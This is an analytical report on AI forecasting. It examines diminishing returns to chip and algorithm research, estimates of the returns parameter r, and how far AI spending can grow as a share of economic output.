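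Memory may be the most pressing limit. The speed at which memory supplies data to the processor has grown by 23% a year, while the speed of 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 62%. A growing share of the processor's theoretical performance therefore goes unused on tasks that move a lot of data, such as generating text with a large language model. Memory speed per dollar rose by less than 8% a year. Adjusting for inflation and assuming the same 5.4% growth in research, that implies an r of just under 2. This estimate is crude because memory has its own manufacturers and research budgets, but an r of 5 or 6 clearly overstates the returns for some of the work that AI chips do.

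Davidson allowed for physical limits by making r fall towards zero as price-performance approaches a maximum. At an r of 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, at 0.5 four times as much, and at zero no amount of research helps. Cotra's maximum is a millionfold gain, or 20 doublings, which would take 34 years at the recent rate of one every 1.7 years. A limit that distant would have little effect on milestones in the next decade unless r starts to fall long before chips reach it.

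Davidson extrapolated from past returns to hardware research and did not study how much further current chip technology can go. He accepted that a closer look might show his forecast to be too optimistic, but he also thought that a new kind of computer might improve faster than today's chips.

### Progress and spending since 2022

According to Epoch AI, the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, after inflation. That is a continuously compounded rate of 40%, well above the 28% that Davidson used for GPUs. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so the increase does not come from lower precision. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, still gives 49%.

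Three years is a short period for this kind of estimate. Price-performance grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty range at 36% to 66%. A longer comparison gives a similar result, though it spans the introduction of tensor cores. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and performs about 200 times as well, so price-performance rose 37-fold, or 49% a year.

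Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Rahman (2024), in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, puts the gain at 40% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find a gain of 55% a year for 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's best chips between 2007 and 2025.

Research spending has also grown quickly. Nvidia's rose from $8.7 billion in the year to January 2024 to $18.5 billion in the year to January 2026. TSMC's grew by 21% in 2025. Stock Alarm's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited*, a page of financial data, lists TSMC's research spending in 2022 as NT$163 billion, which implies growth of about 15% a year since then. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research, or 14% of sales, according to its *Q4 2025 and full-year financial results* (2026). Davidson's figure of 17% a year looks reasonable for TSMC but far too low for Nvidia.

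Returns have probably not worsened since 2022. With price-performance growing at 40% a year, r would be below 5.2 only if cumulative research had grown by more than 7.7% a year. For that growth rate to rise from 5.4% to above 7.7%, the whole industry would have had to increase its yearly research budget by more than 25% a year for three years. Nvidia increased its budget that fast, but it accounted for only about a twentieth of the industry's research in 2021.

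A moderate decline is still possible. At the bottom of Epoch AI's range, r would be below 5.2 if cumulative research had grown by just 6% a year. Measured against Nvidia's own research budget, r also fell slightly, from 2 in the earlier period to about 1.7 in the three years to January 2026. The company spent about $40 billion on research in those three years, roughly as much as in all its earlier years together, while price-performance doubled about 1.7 times. But chips take years to design, and much of that money has gone into products that are not yet on sale.

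Premise 1 holds even if r has not changed, because each doubling still takes more research than the last. For now, money from the AI boom is paying for the extra research.

### AI in chip design

AI already does some chip design. Google has used the machine-learning system AlphaChip to arrange the components of several generations of its TPUs, although other researchers dispute how much better its layouts are than those from conventional software. In 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests code, had found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and that Google had adopted the simpler version for a future TPU. Both contributions are small compared with a 49% yearly gain.

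Equipment makers are also interested in AI. ASML invested €1.3 billion in Mistral AI, a French AI company, to speed up work on lithography, according to Quartr's *ASML (ASML) Q4 2025 Pre Recorded earnings summary*. The investment is evidence of what ASML expects from AI, but it doesn't show how much AI has achieved in lithography so far.

If AI does more of the hardware research, each dollar spent will buy more of it, and Davidson's measure of r could rise even as the underlying problems get harder. Better chips would also make AI cheaper to run, which could speed up chip design further. The gains should come soonest in circuit design, which engineers can largely test in simulation. A new manufacturing process takes longer, because engineers have to build it, run silicon through it and find out why some of the chips fail.

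## Returns to research on AI software

Each improvement in algorithms, as in chips, seems to take more research than the last, so premises 1 and 2 probably hold for AI software too. Returns are lower than for chips, with most estimates of r between 0.8 and 2.5, compared with about 5 for chips. At those values, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes between 1.3 and 2.4 times as much research as the last. The evidence for software is also much weaker. Economists could test their equations against the slowdown in chips after 2008, but research on AI software has kept expanding since 2012, and nobody has measured the expansion well.

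### How fast algorithms improve

OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an influential image-recognition model from 2012, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020. Algorithmic efficiency therefore rose by 68% a year (52% if continuously compounded).

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two common ways to measure such gains. Some researchers pick a test score, find models that reached it with less and less computation, and draw a line through them. Few models qualify, so the line may rest on a handful of points, and the method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain per year. Others fit an equation that relates performance, computation and release date across a large set of models. This method uses more data but needs stronger assumptions, such as that all companies have equally good algorithms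 at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that dropping this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

The estimates in the table's second, third and fourth rows come from studies that *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) brings together. ImageNet is a standard test of image recognition, and open-weight models are ones that anyone can download.

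| What the researchers measured | Period | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to match AlexNet | 2012–2020 | 1.7× | |
| Computation for a fixed score on ImageNet | from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–8× |
| Computation to train an equally good language model | 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on a science test, after removing hardware gains | 2024–2025 | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
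| Epoch AI's best guess for all training | early 2026 | 10× | 2–50× |

Recent estimates tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combined many tests into a single scale of capability and estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation it used. If they overestimated it more for recent models than for older ones, they attributed to computation some gains that came from algorithms, and their estimates of algorithmic progress are too low.

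Much of the gain called "algorithmic" comes from better training data. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, it would have risen about a millionfold between the two models. Changes in design can't easily explain a gain that large, because the models have similar designs. Better data can make a large difference. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train.

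AI companies now spend billions of dollars on data, including the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Estimates of r based only on the number of researchers omit this spending. If data spending has grown faster than the number of researchers, as seems likely, those estimates are too high.

### Davidson's estimate

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* took its rate of progress, 52% a year, from the AlexNet study. Its measure of research came from a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, who counted paper authors in three branches of machine learning and weighted them by scientists' average salaries in each country. Adjusted for inflation, this research input grew by 20% a year in computer vision between 2012 and 2020, by 36% in language processing, and by 42% in work on graphs (networks of linked data points). Dividing the 52% rate of progress by the 20% growth in vision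 research gives an r of about 2.5.

Davidson then halved it to 1.25. Image recognition gives researchers quick, clear feedback, and he agreed with Cotra that they would probably be slower to reduce the computation needed for a kind of system nobody has built. He also suspected that people measure progress mostly where it is fastest. His one reason for a smaller adjustment was that some new methods save more computation in large training runs than in small ones.

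The halving is a judgement, so Davidson let r vary from 0.8 to 5 in his simulations. Using 2.5 instead of 1.25 brought full automation forward by about three years. He also thought the 20% figure might be too high, because the number of distinct authors is a poor proxy for the number of full-time researchers, and because cumulative research had probably grown more slowly than the yearly counts. Either problem would mean the true r is higher.

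### Chess programs and other software

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program, because it had better records. Its developers test each proposed change and estimate how much it raises the program's rating. Extra computation also raises the rating, so the researchers could express each improvement as the amount of computation with the same effect. They used the number of tests as research input. According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they estimated r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 is possible.

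They also studied four domains where they had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors:

- computer vision
- reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error
- SAT solvers, which look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions
- linear programming, a method of finding the best plan under fixed constraints

The median estimate of r was above 1 in all four cases, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. Erdil and his colleagues trusted the chess estimate most because it had the best data. But the chess program Stockfish may be a poor guide to AI companies, because it has one narrow purpose and its developers can't switch to a different kind of task when progress gets hard.

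The definition of efficiency also varied between the vision data, which measure the computation needed for training, and the reinforcement-learning data, which measure the number of attempts a system needs to learn a task. Neither set of data measures the computation needed to run a finished model, which determines how many AI researchers could run on a given set of chips.

### Estimates for language models

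Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, repeated the exercise for vision and reinforcement learning and added language models. They used the number of published papers as research input and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The central value was 1.26 for vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Reinforcement learning had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

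Other estimates overlap with these. Tadepalli's comparison lists a value of 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6) from Davidson and Houlden (2025), based on computer vision, and a range of 1 to 4 from *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025). Several of the estimates reuse the same vision data, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Tadepalli estimated the rate of software progress by giving half the weight to the decline in the cost of running models and dividing the other half among three estimates based on training. The result was a growth rate of 0.92 a year, or a 2.5-fold annual gain. He divided this by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, 0.86 a year (about 2.4-fold), to get an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The periods don't match well, since the staff figures start in late 2022 and the cost figures in April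 2024.

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on Ho and Whitfill's central values to argue that diminishing returns would not stop automated research from speeding up, though they acknowledge substantial uncertainty. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and even that estimate assumes that papers are a good measure of research.

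### Why the ranges are so wide

Part of the uncertainty in r comes from the rate of progress. The computation needed to train an equally good language model halved every 8.4 months by one estimate, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This threefold range carries over directly into r. Researchers usually have only an average rate for the whole period, so they must assume progress was steady and can't check whether it sped up or slowed down as research expanded. Such changes would be the best evidence about returns.

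Counting authors or papers adds further errors. A student who contributes to one paper counts as much as someone who has worked on algorithms full-time for ten years. Weighting authors by the average salary in their country does not correct for this, because new researchers are mostly young and earn less than the average. These counts also omit people who train models at companies without publishing.

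Ideas also move between fields. The Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections, which let information skip over layers of a network. That idea drew heavily on work in computer vision, yet a count of language papers leaves out the vision researchers who developed it. Adding all vision papers would be no better, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

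Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computation from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a continuously compounded rate of 0.85 a year and computation at 1.3. They guessed that computation accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of research and weighted the two accordingly, which gives a growth rate of 1.15 for research input. Algorithmic efficiency grew at 1.1, or threefold a year, and dividing this by the growth in research input gives an r of about 0.96. Counting staff alone would give about 1.3.

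The next table applies the same division to other rates of progress. The middle column uses Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, and the last column uses Ho and Whitfill's combined measure.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r, counting staff | r, counting staff and computation |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3× | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 6× | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10× | 2.7 | 2.0 |

As with chips, a broader count of research gives a higher r. Research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector have grown by about 23% a year, and dividing by that rate would make r about four times as high as in the middle column. Research outside OpenAI surely helps the company, which often builds on academic work. But an idea that works in a small university experiment may fail in a large training run, so the broad count probably includes a lot of research that never improved the leading models.

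This uncertainty matters a great deal for whether AI can speed up its own development, because the estimates in the table fall on both sides of the threshold, r = 1. It matters less for how a spending ceiling would affect human research. If research input grew by 3% a year, algorithmic efficiency would eventually double every 29 years with an r of 0.8 and every nine years with an r of 2.7. Both are far slower than the current rate of sixfold a year, at which efficiency doubles in less than five months.

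The slowdown would also come sooner than for chips. When research input has grown 2.4-fold a year for a long time, all past research equals only about 14 months of work at the current rate. If the budget then stopped growing, cumulative input would double in the next 14 months and the pace of improvement would halve, assuming no parallelisation penalty. If research input had instead grown by 10% a year, the pace would take a decade to halve.

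### Algorithms that pay off at large scale

All these estimates come from a period when computation and algorithms improved together. Better hardware may have helped researchers find better algorithms by letting them test more complex ideas. In that case, dividing progress by the number of researchers overstates the researchers' own contribution.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the efficiency gained from a new design can depend on how much computation is used. They trained old and new designs at several small scales and compared how much computation each needed. A modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older design for processing language, at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Its advantage therefore grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in computation.

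Gundlach and colleagues estimated that efficiency rose by a factor of 6,930 between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else. Most of the scale-dependent gain came from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data (known as Chinchilla, after the model that demonstrated it).

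Such algorithms can make research look productive when nobody is discovering anything. Suppose developers adopt the Transformer and never improve it, while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, roughly their historical rate. Efficiency measured against the LSTM still rises about 1.9-fold a year, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Dividing this growth by the growth in staff would give an r of about 0.7.

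This strengthens the case for delay in a way that r does not capture. Once spending on training reaches a ceiling, training runs grow little faster than chips improve. If they grew at the recent rate of chip improvement, 49% a year, the Transformer's advantage would rise by only about 18% a year instead of 90%. The growth rates of spending, price-performance and algorithmic efficiency are therefore linked, and a forecast that assumes slower growth in spending but the same trend in algorithms is too optimistic.

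Gains that depend on scale should also count as returns to research, though. Researchers had to invent the Transformer, and it was already better than the LSTM at the scale of its time. The gains that do not depend on scale amount to 9% a year, and dividing that by Tadepalli's staff growth would give an r of just 0.1. Tadepalli included this figure in his average with a weight of one-sixth. Without it, his estimate of r would be about 1.26 instead of 1.07.

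Gundlach and colleagues also limited their experiments to models trained with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, then extrapolated to 10²³, a hundred thousand times as much. They did not account for gains from better data or from post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. These gains seem to matter more now than they did before 2023. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before its essay without much growth in training computation, so larger scale can't explain the improvement. Kaplan's account of the 2026 Claude models supports the same conclusion. He still described computation as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so the computation that confounds estimates of software progress may now be the computation used for experiments rather than training runs.

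### Davidson's reply

If AI did all the research on its own software while the stock of chips stayed fixed, training runs could not grow much, and algorithms that need larger scale would help less than they have so far. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) and Epoch AI both discuss this as a possible obstacle to self-sustaining acceleration. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) agrees that estimates of r should come down but thinks the correction is small.

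The correction depends on how much training runs grow between one measurement and the next. In Davidson's example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP, so the company reports a gain of about threefold. To remove the effect of scale, it should test the 2026 algorithms at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP. If the old algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that result, the gain is 2.5-fold. The correction lowers the growth rate, and therefore r, by about a quarter in this example.

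Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months. Training runs grow much less than threefold in that time, so the correction would be even smaller. Each new comparison also starts from the latest algorithms, so a company that has already adopted the Transformer doesn't keep counting its growing advantage over the LSTM as new progress.

His argument applies to companies that measure this way. It applies less well to the published estimates of r, most of which rely on data covering roughly a decade. At 4.5-fold a year, training runs grow more than a millionfold in ten years. Davidson has asked companies to publish the data needed for the correction. Until they do, the rumours he has heard of tenfold yearly gains are weak evidence for a high r.

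### Test scores have a ceiling

Some apparent evidence of falling returns is also misleading. A preprint of December 2025 reported that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 to 3.6 percentage points while spending rose. Gains have to shrink as models approach the maximum score of 100%, so the decline isn't good evidence that AI research had become much less productive.

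Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, so its odds of a right answer are 1 to 1, and research multiplies those odds by 2.5 every year. Over four years, the score rises from 50% to 71%, 86%, 94% and 97.5%. The yearly gain falls from 21 points to 3.5, although the odds improve at a constant rate. The gain can shrink even when progress speeds up. If the odds are multiplied by 2.5 in the first year, 3 in the second, 4 in the third and 5 in the fourth, the yearly gain falls from 21 points to less than 3.

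The same scores are compatible with a real slowdown, so they don't show whether one has occurred. To estimate r, a researcher needs to know how many times the technology has doubled, and a rise from 94% to 97.5% doesn't correspond to a fixed number of doublings. It could reflect a small improvement or a large one, depending on how hard the remaining questions are.

MMLU is still useful for comparing how much computation models need to reach a fixed score, which is the standard measure of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI used it this way to compare OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, with the company's much later gpt-oss-20b, which took about the same amount of computation to train but scored far higher. From the relationship between computation and scores in OpenAI's models, Epoch AI inferred that efficiency had risen two- to fivefold a year. Even this method can exaggerate progress when developers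 tune their models to a well-known test.

### Why returns might fall

Developers of language models have already made some of the easiest improvements. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from the training data and correcting the balance between data and model size.

Researchers may also be crowding into the same topics. An October 2026 preprint covering 7.2 million papers reports that research topics have narrowed. If more people now work on similar ideas, the parallelisation penalty will be larger, even if good ideas have not become harder to find. Funders could reverse this loss, unlike the loss from easy discoveries running out, by paying for more varied work.

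Researchers also converge on a topic when it is unusually productive, as they did on the Transformer, so narrowing alone doesn't show that returns have fallen. A field can gain more from improving one good design than from exploring many poor ones. To tell crowding from success, researchers would have to compare how much algorithmic efficiency improved per researcher in narrow and broad areas. Paper counts alone aren't enough for this comparison, and much of the relevant work now takes place inside companies that don't publish it.

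## How far spending on AI can rise as a share of the economy

The further the share of output going to research and AI computation can rise, the later the limit in premise 3 will slow AI progress. In 2026, spending on AI and data centres equals about 2% of American output. This is more than twice the Apollo programme's share at its peak, and it is still rising quickly.

### A flat share still grows

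Once AI spending reaches its maximum share of the economy, it can still grow as fast as the economy, but the number of researchers it pays for grows more slowly if wages rise. Suppose output grows by 3% a year, with 1 percentage point coming from a larger workforce and 2 from higher output per worker, and wages rise as fast as output per worker. In inflation-adjusted dollars, a research budget that stays at a fixed share of output then grows by 3% a year, but each researcher also costs 2% more, so the number of researchers grows by only 1% a year. After 30 years, the budget is 2.4 times as large but pays for only 1.35 times as many researchers.

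Measuring research in dollars rather than researchers can more than double the forecast rate of improvement. In an invented example, a technology improved by 30% a year while research spending grew by 8%, wages by 2% and the number of researchers by 6%. Its r is 3.75 measured in dollars and 5 measured in researchers, and both values fit the past equally well. Once spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it grows by 3% a year and the number of researchers by 1%. The first value then implies improvement of about 11% a year (3.75 × 3%) and the second 5% (5 × 1%). The forecasts differ because pay rises made up a quarter of the growth in spending before the ceiling and make up two-thirds of it afterwards. A forecast in dollars, such as Davidson's, counts pay rises as research in both periods.

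The answer is probably somewhere in between, since research budgets also buy equipment and, for AI software, a lot of computation. Computation gets cheaper every year, so a constant share would still buy a fast-growing amount of it.

### The ceilings forecasters chose

Cotra capped spending on a single training run at 1% of the largest economy's output. She based this on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, which suggested that a government could spend about 0.75% of output a year for four years. Transformative AI would be worth more, so she raised this to 1% a year for five years, or 5% of one year's output. She assumed the whole project would cost five times as much as its final training run, which leaves 1% for the run. According to Epoch AI, she expected spending to climb rapidly until 2025 and more slowly after that.

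In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains his far higher ceiling of 10% of world output, which covers all the computation in the world. About 60% of output goes to wages, and if AI takes over the role of human brains, the world might pay a similar share to rent the chips. He cut 60% to 10% because running AI has other costs, and because a shortage of physical inputs could make extra thinking less valuable.

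Davidson's draft is inconsistent about this figure. Right after giving it as 10%, he asks "Why 30%?", and he uses 30% again to set the ceiling on hardware research. He supposes that chip revenue is heading for $30 trillion a year and that revenue is about six times research spending, which would put research at $5 trillion. He halves this to $2.5 trillion, or 3% of world output, because all the research in the world cost only about $2 trillion. The same steps starting from 10% would give about $0.8 trillion, or 1% of world output. That matches the cap in his published model, so 1% is probably the better figure.

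Cotra's ceiling is an estimate of what a government would pay for AI it does not yet have, while Davidson's is an estimate of what AI would earn once it does much of the world's work. His 10% is therefore weak evidence of how much investors will spend before AI reaches the economic milestones, and premise 4 depends on that earlier spending.

So far, growth in spending has followed both forecasts quite well. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that Cotra and Davidson were close on willingness to spend but much too low on algorithmic progress. Spending has not yet reached the ceilings in the forecasts, so these results do not test them.

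### How long spending can outgrow the economy

If spending grows at a rate g and output at a rate n, the share of output grows at g − n. The time until the share reaches its ceiling is

T = ln(ceiling share / present share) / (g − n)

with both growth rates continuously compounded.

Davidson based his guess of 17% annual growth in hardware research spending on a mixed set of precedents. American spending on defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and spending on space research grew by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. Between 2016 and 2021, research spending grew by 19% a year at Nvidia and 17% at ASML, but only 4% to 5% at TSMC.

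If spending grows by 17% a year, it would rise from $70 billion to $2.5 trillion in about 21 years (ln 35.7 / 0.17). But the ceiling is a share of output, so if output grows by 3% a year, spending would take a little over 25 years to reach it (ln 35.7 / 0.14). With the 1% ceiling, it would take about 18 years. A ceiling only a third as high shortens the time by less than eight years because spending triples as a share of output in that period.

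By the time research spending reached the 3% ceiling, cumulative research would be about 25 times its 2022 level. At an r of 5.2, that would produce 24 doublings of price-performance, more than the 20 that Cotra thought chips could ever achieve. The 1% ceiling would allow about 15 doublings, or a 30,000-fold gain. Neither figure accounts for r falling as chips approach physical limits, but both suggest that a shortage of money for chip research is not the most urgent problem for AI progress.

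### What the world spends in 2026

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year, almost three times as much as in 2024. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also counts SpaceX, which includes the AI developer xAI, for a total of up to $828 billion.

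Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* equates that sum with about 2% of American output, which implies output of roughly $32 trillion. The four companies' spending is then about 2.3% of output. Some of that spending is not for AI. Silicon Canals reports that the research firm CreditSights estimates that about 75% of the large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 is for AI. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that company accounts increasingly leave out part of the build-out, because companies lease data centres as well as building them.

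*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an analysis for Epoch AI, gives a much lower figure of 0.8% of output in the first quarter of 2026. Most of the gap comes from differences in what is counted and when. The four companies spent about $133 billion in that quarter, an annual rate of about 1.65% of output. Three-quarters of that is 1.2%. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of such spending takes place in the United States, which leaves a little under 0.9%. The close match with 0.8% is partly luck, since other companies build data centres too.

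*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard expects the world to spend $800 billion on AI and data centres in 2026. More than 80% of that spending is American. World output is about four times American output, so $800 billion is about 0.6% of world output.

Research takes much less. Semiconductor research cost about $80 billion in 2022. If that spending has since grown by between 5% and 17% a year, it is now between $100 billion and $160 billion, or around 0.1% of world output. Research of all kinds took about 2% of world output in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on computation in mid-2025, up from $6 billion in mid-2024.

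### Earlier booms and mobilisations

The table compares AI with earlier projects. The shares for the Manhattan Project and Apollo come from *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), and those for telecoms and housing come from *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026). The rest come from an investor's blog post, *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, and are less reliable.

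| Spending | Peak year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1940s | 0.4% |
| Apollo programme | 1960s | 0.8% |
| Telecoms networks | 2000 | 1.2% |
| AI and data centres | 2026, still rising | about 2% |
| Interstate highways | 1964 | 2.0% |
| Railways | 1870 | 6.0% |
| Housing | 2005 | 6.6% |
| First World War | 1918 | 12.3% |
| Second World War | 1944 | 37.8% |

The blog post gives 0.9% for the Manhattan Project, more than twice Berg and Ho's figure. The project cost about $2 billion over several years, and American output in 1945 was about $230 billion, so the higher figure seems to be the whole cost divided by a single year's output.

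Cotra's two precedents were poor guides to the industry's total spending. Apollo's peak share of the economy would be about $244 billion a year now, and four companies spent nearly that much in three months. However, her cap applied to a single training run, and a run would have to cost $320 billion to reach 1% of American output. If OpenAI's spending on computation kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach 1% of output around the end of 2029, but a single run would cost that much only if the company used all of that computation for it.

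Investment in railways and housing suggests that private investors can put 6% of output into one kind of asset. But tracks and houses last for decades, while Berg and Ho write off AI chips over four years. At that rate, maintaining a $1 trillion stock of chips costs about $250 billion a year. That makes a high share harder to sustain, and if investors lost confidence, the stock would shrink within a few years. The telecoms boom ended with a collapse in investment and a mild recession.

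Governments reached those wartime shares through rationing and direct orders, and sustained them for only a few years. The shares show how much an economy can redirect under compulsion, but they are weak evidence of how much private investors would be willing to fund.

### The runway from 2026

According to AskFuzz, Goldman Sachs expects American AI investment to rise from 1.8% of output in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028, and notes that earlier technology booms typically peaked at 2% to 5%. The next table applies the runway formula to the top of that range and to the two figures in Davidson's draft, starting from 2% of American output and 0.6% of world output.

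Spending by the four largest companies has grown by about 71% a year since 2024. Several banks expect it to reach $1 trillion in 2027, which would be growth of about 37%. Davidson estimates that the world could expand its supply of chips at a rate equivalent to 25% a year after inflation. Economic output grows by 3% a year after inflation, or 5% before it.

| Ceiling | Room to grow, relative to output | Years at 71% | Years at 37% | Years at 25% |
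|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of US output | 2.5-fold | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 10% of world output | 16-fold | 6 | 10 | 14 |
| 30% of world output | 47-fold | 8 | 14 | 20 |

If investors treat AI like earlier technologies, the share levels off between about 2028 and 2031. The higher ceilings apply only if AI earns far more than it does now. Financial analysts seem to expect something close to the first case. Slok reports a consensus that the large cloud companies' capital spending will be about 3% of American output every year from 2027 to 2029. But such forecasts have tended to be too low. The four companies' spending plans for 2026 totaled about $640 billion in January and at least $720 billion by July.

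Davidson estimated that going from 20% to 100% automation would take about 13 doublings of effective compute. A 2.5-fold rise in spending would provide only 1.3 of them, and even a 16-fold rise would provide only 4. Most of the rest would have to come from better chips and algorithms.

Developers can also give a single training run a larger share of the computers that already exist. Davidson thought one run could use up to 10% of the world's computation, for instance by taking 30% of all chips for four months. Under that limit, the largest run in 2022 could have grown by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 without new chips, and he expected this factor to shrink to between 10 and 100 by 2030. The largest run can therefore keep growing for a while after total spending levels off, but this source of growth ends once a run reaches the maximum share.

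Starting from the 2026 figures, spending on hardware research would reach the 1% ceiling in 15 to 18 years if it grew at Davidson's rate of 17% a year. It would take only six to eight years if the whole industry raised its research budgets as fast as Nvidia has since early 2024, by 46% a year.

### Why investors go step by step

Spending may slow well before it reaches any of these ceilings if investors doubt that AI will pay off. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation built by Epoch AI, estimates how much would be invested without such doubts. Its baseline has a planner who knows in advance how AI will pay off and invests to maximise consumption over time. The optimal investment in AI today is then $25 trillion, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious. An optional part of the model makes the returns uncertain, which should reduce investment. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tried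 to raise $7 trillion for chips and data centres in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

Epoch AI argues that investors will instead raise spending perhaps tenfold at a time, wait for the resulting products to earn money, and then decide whether to continue. Each wait is longer than the last, because larger investments require slower kinds of construction:

| Investment in computation by one developer | What it requires | Lead time |
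|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to lead times on average. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing equipment when Epoch AI made the estimate, and at 2.2-fold growth a year it would have had $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer lead times delay this to about 2035. Adding just one year for each tenfold increase would explain only about two of those five years. Epoch AI's delay is longer because it assumes the extra waits accumulate as the investment grows.

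The argument's weakest assumption is that investors wait for results. The large cloud companies raised their spending plans during 2026, while many of their earlier projects were still under construction. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI accepts that lead times might lengthen by only half as much as it expects, and that better tests of AI's economic value could let investors decide sooner.

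Still, there were signs of strain by October 2026. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late. The four companies' forecasts imply that they will spend $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter, about as much as in the third. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that all of the five largest spenders except Microsoft spent more on capital investment in the third quarter than the cash their operations brought in. They are turning to lenders, which can raise borrowing costs for everyone else. On October 30, companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology stocks, lost over $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about this spending. A single day's fall is weak evidence, but a company can't spend more than its cash flow for long unless its lenders and shareholders allow it.

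### Power, factories and people

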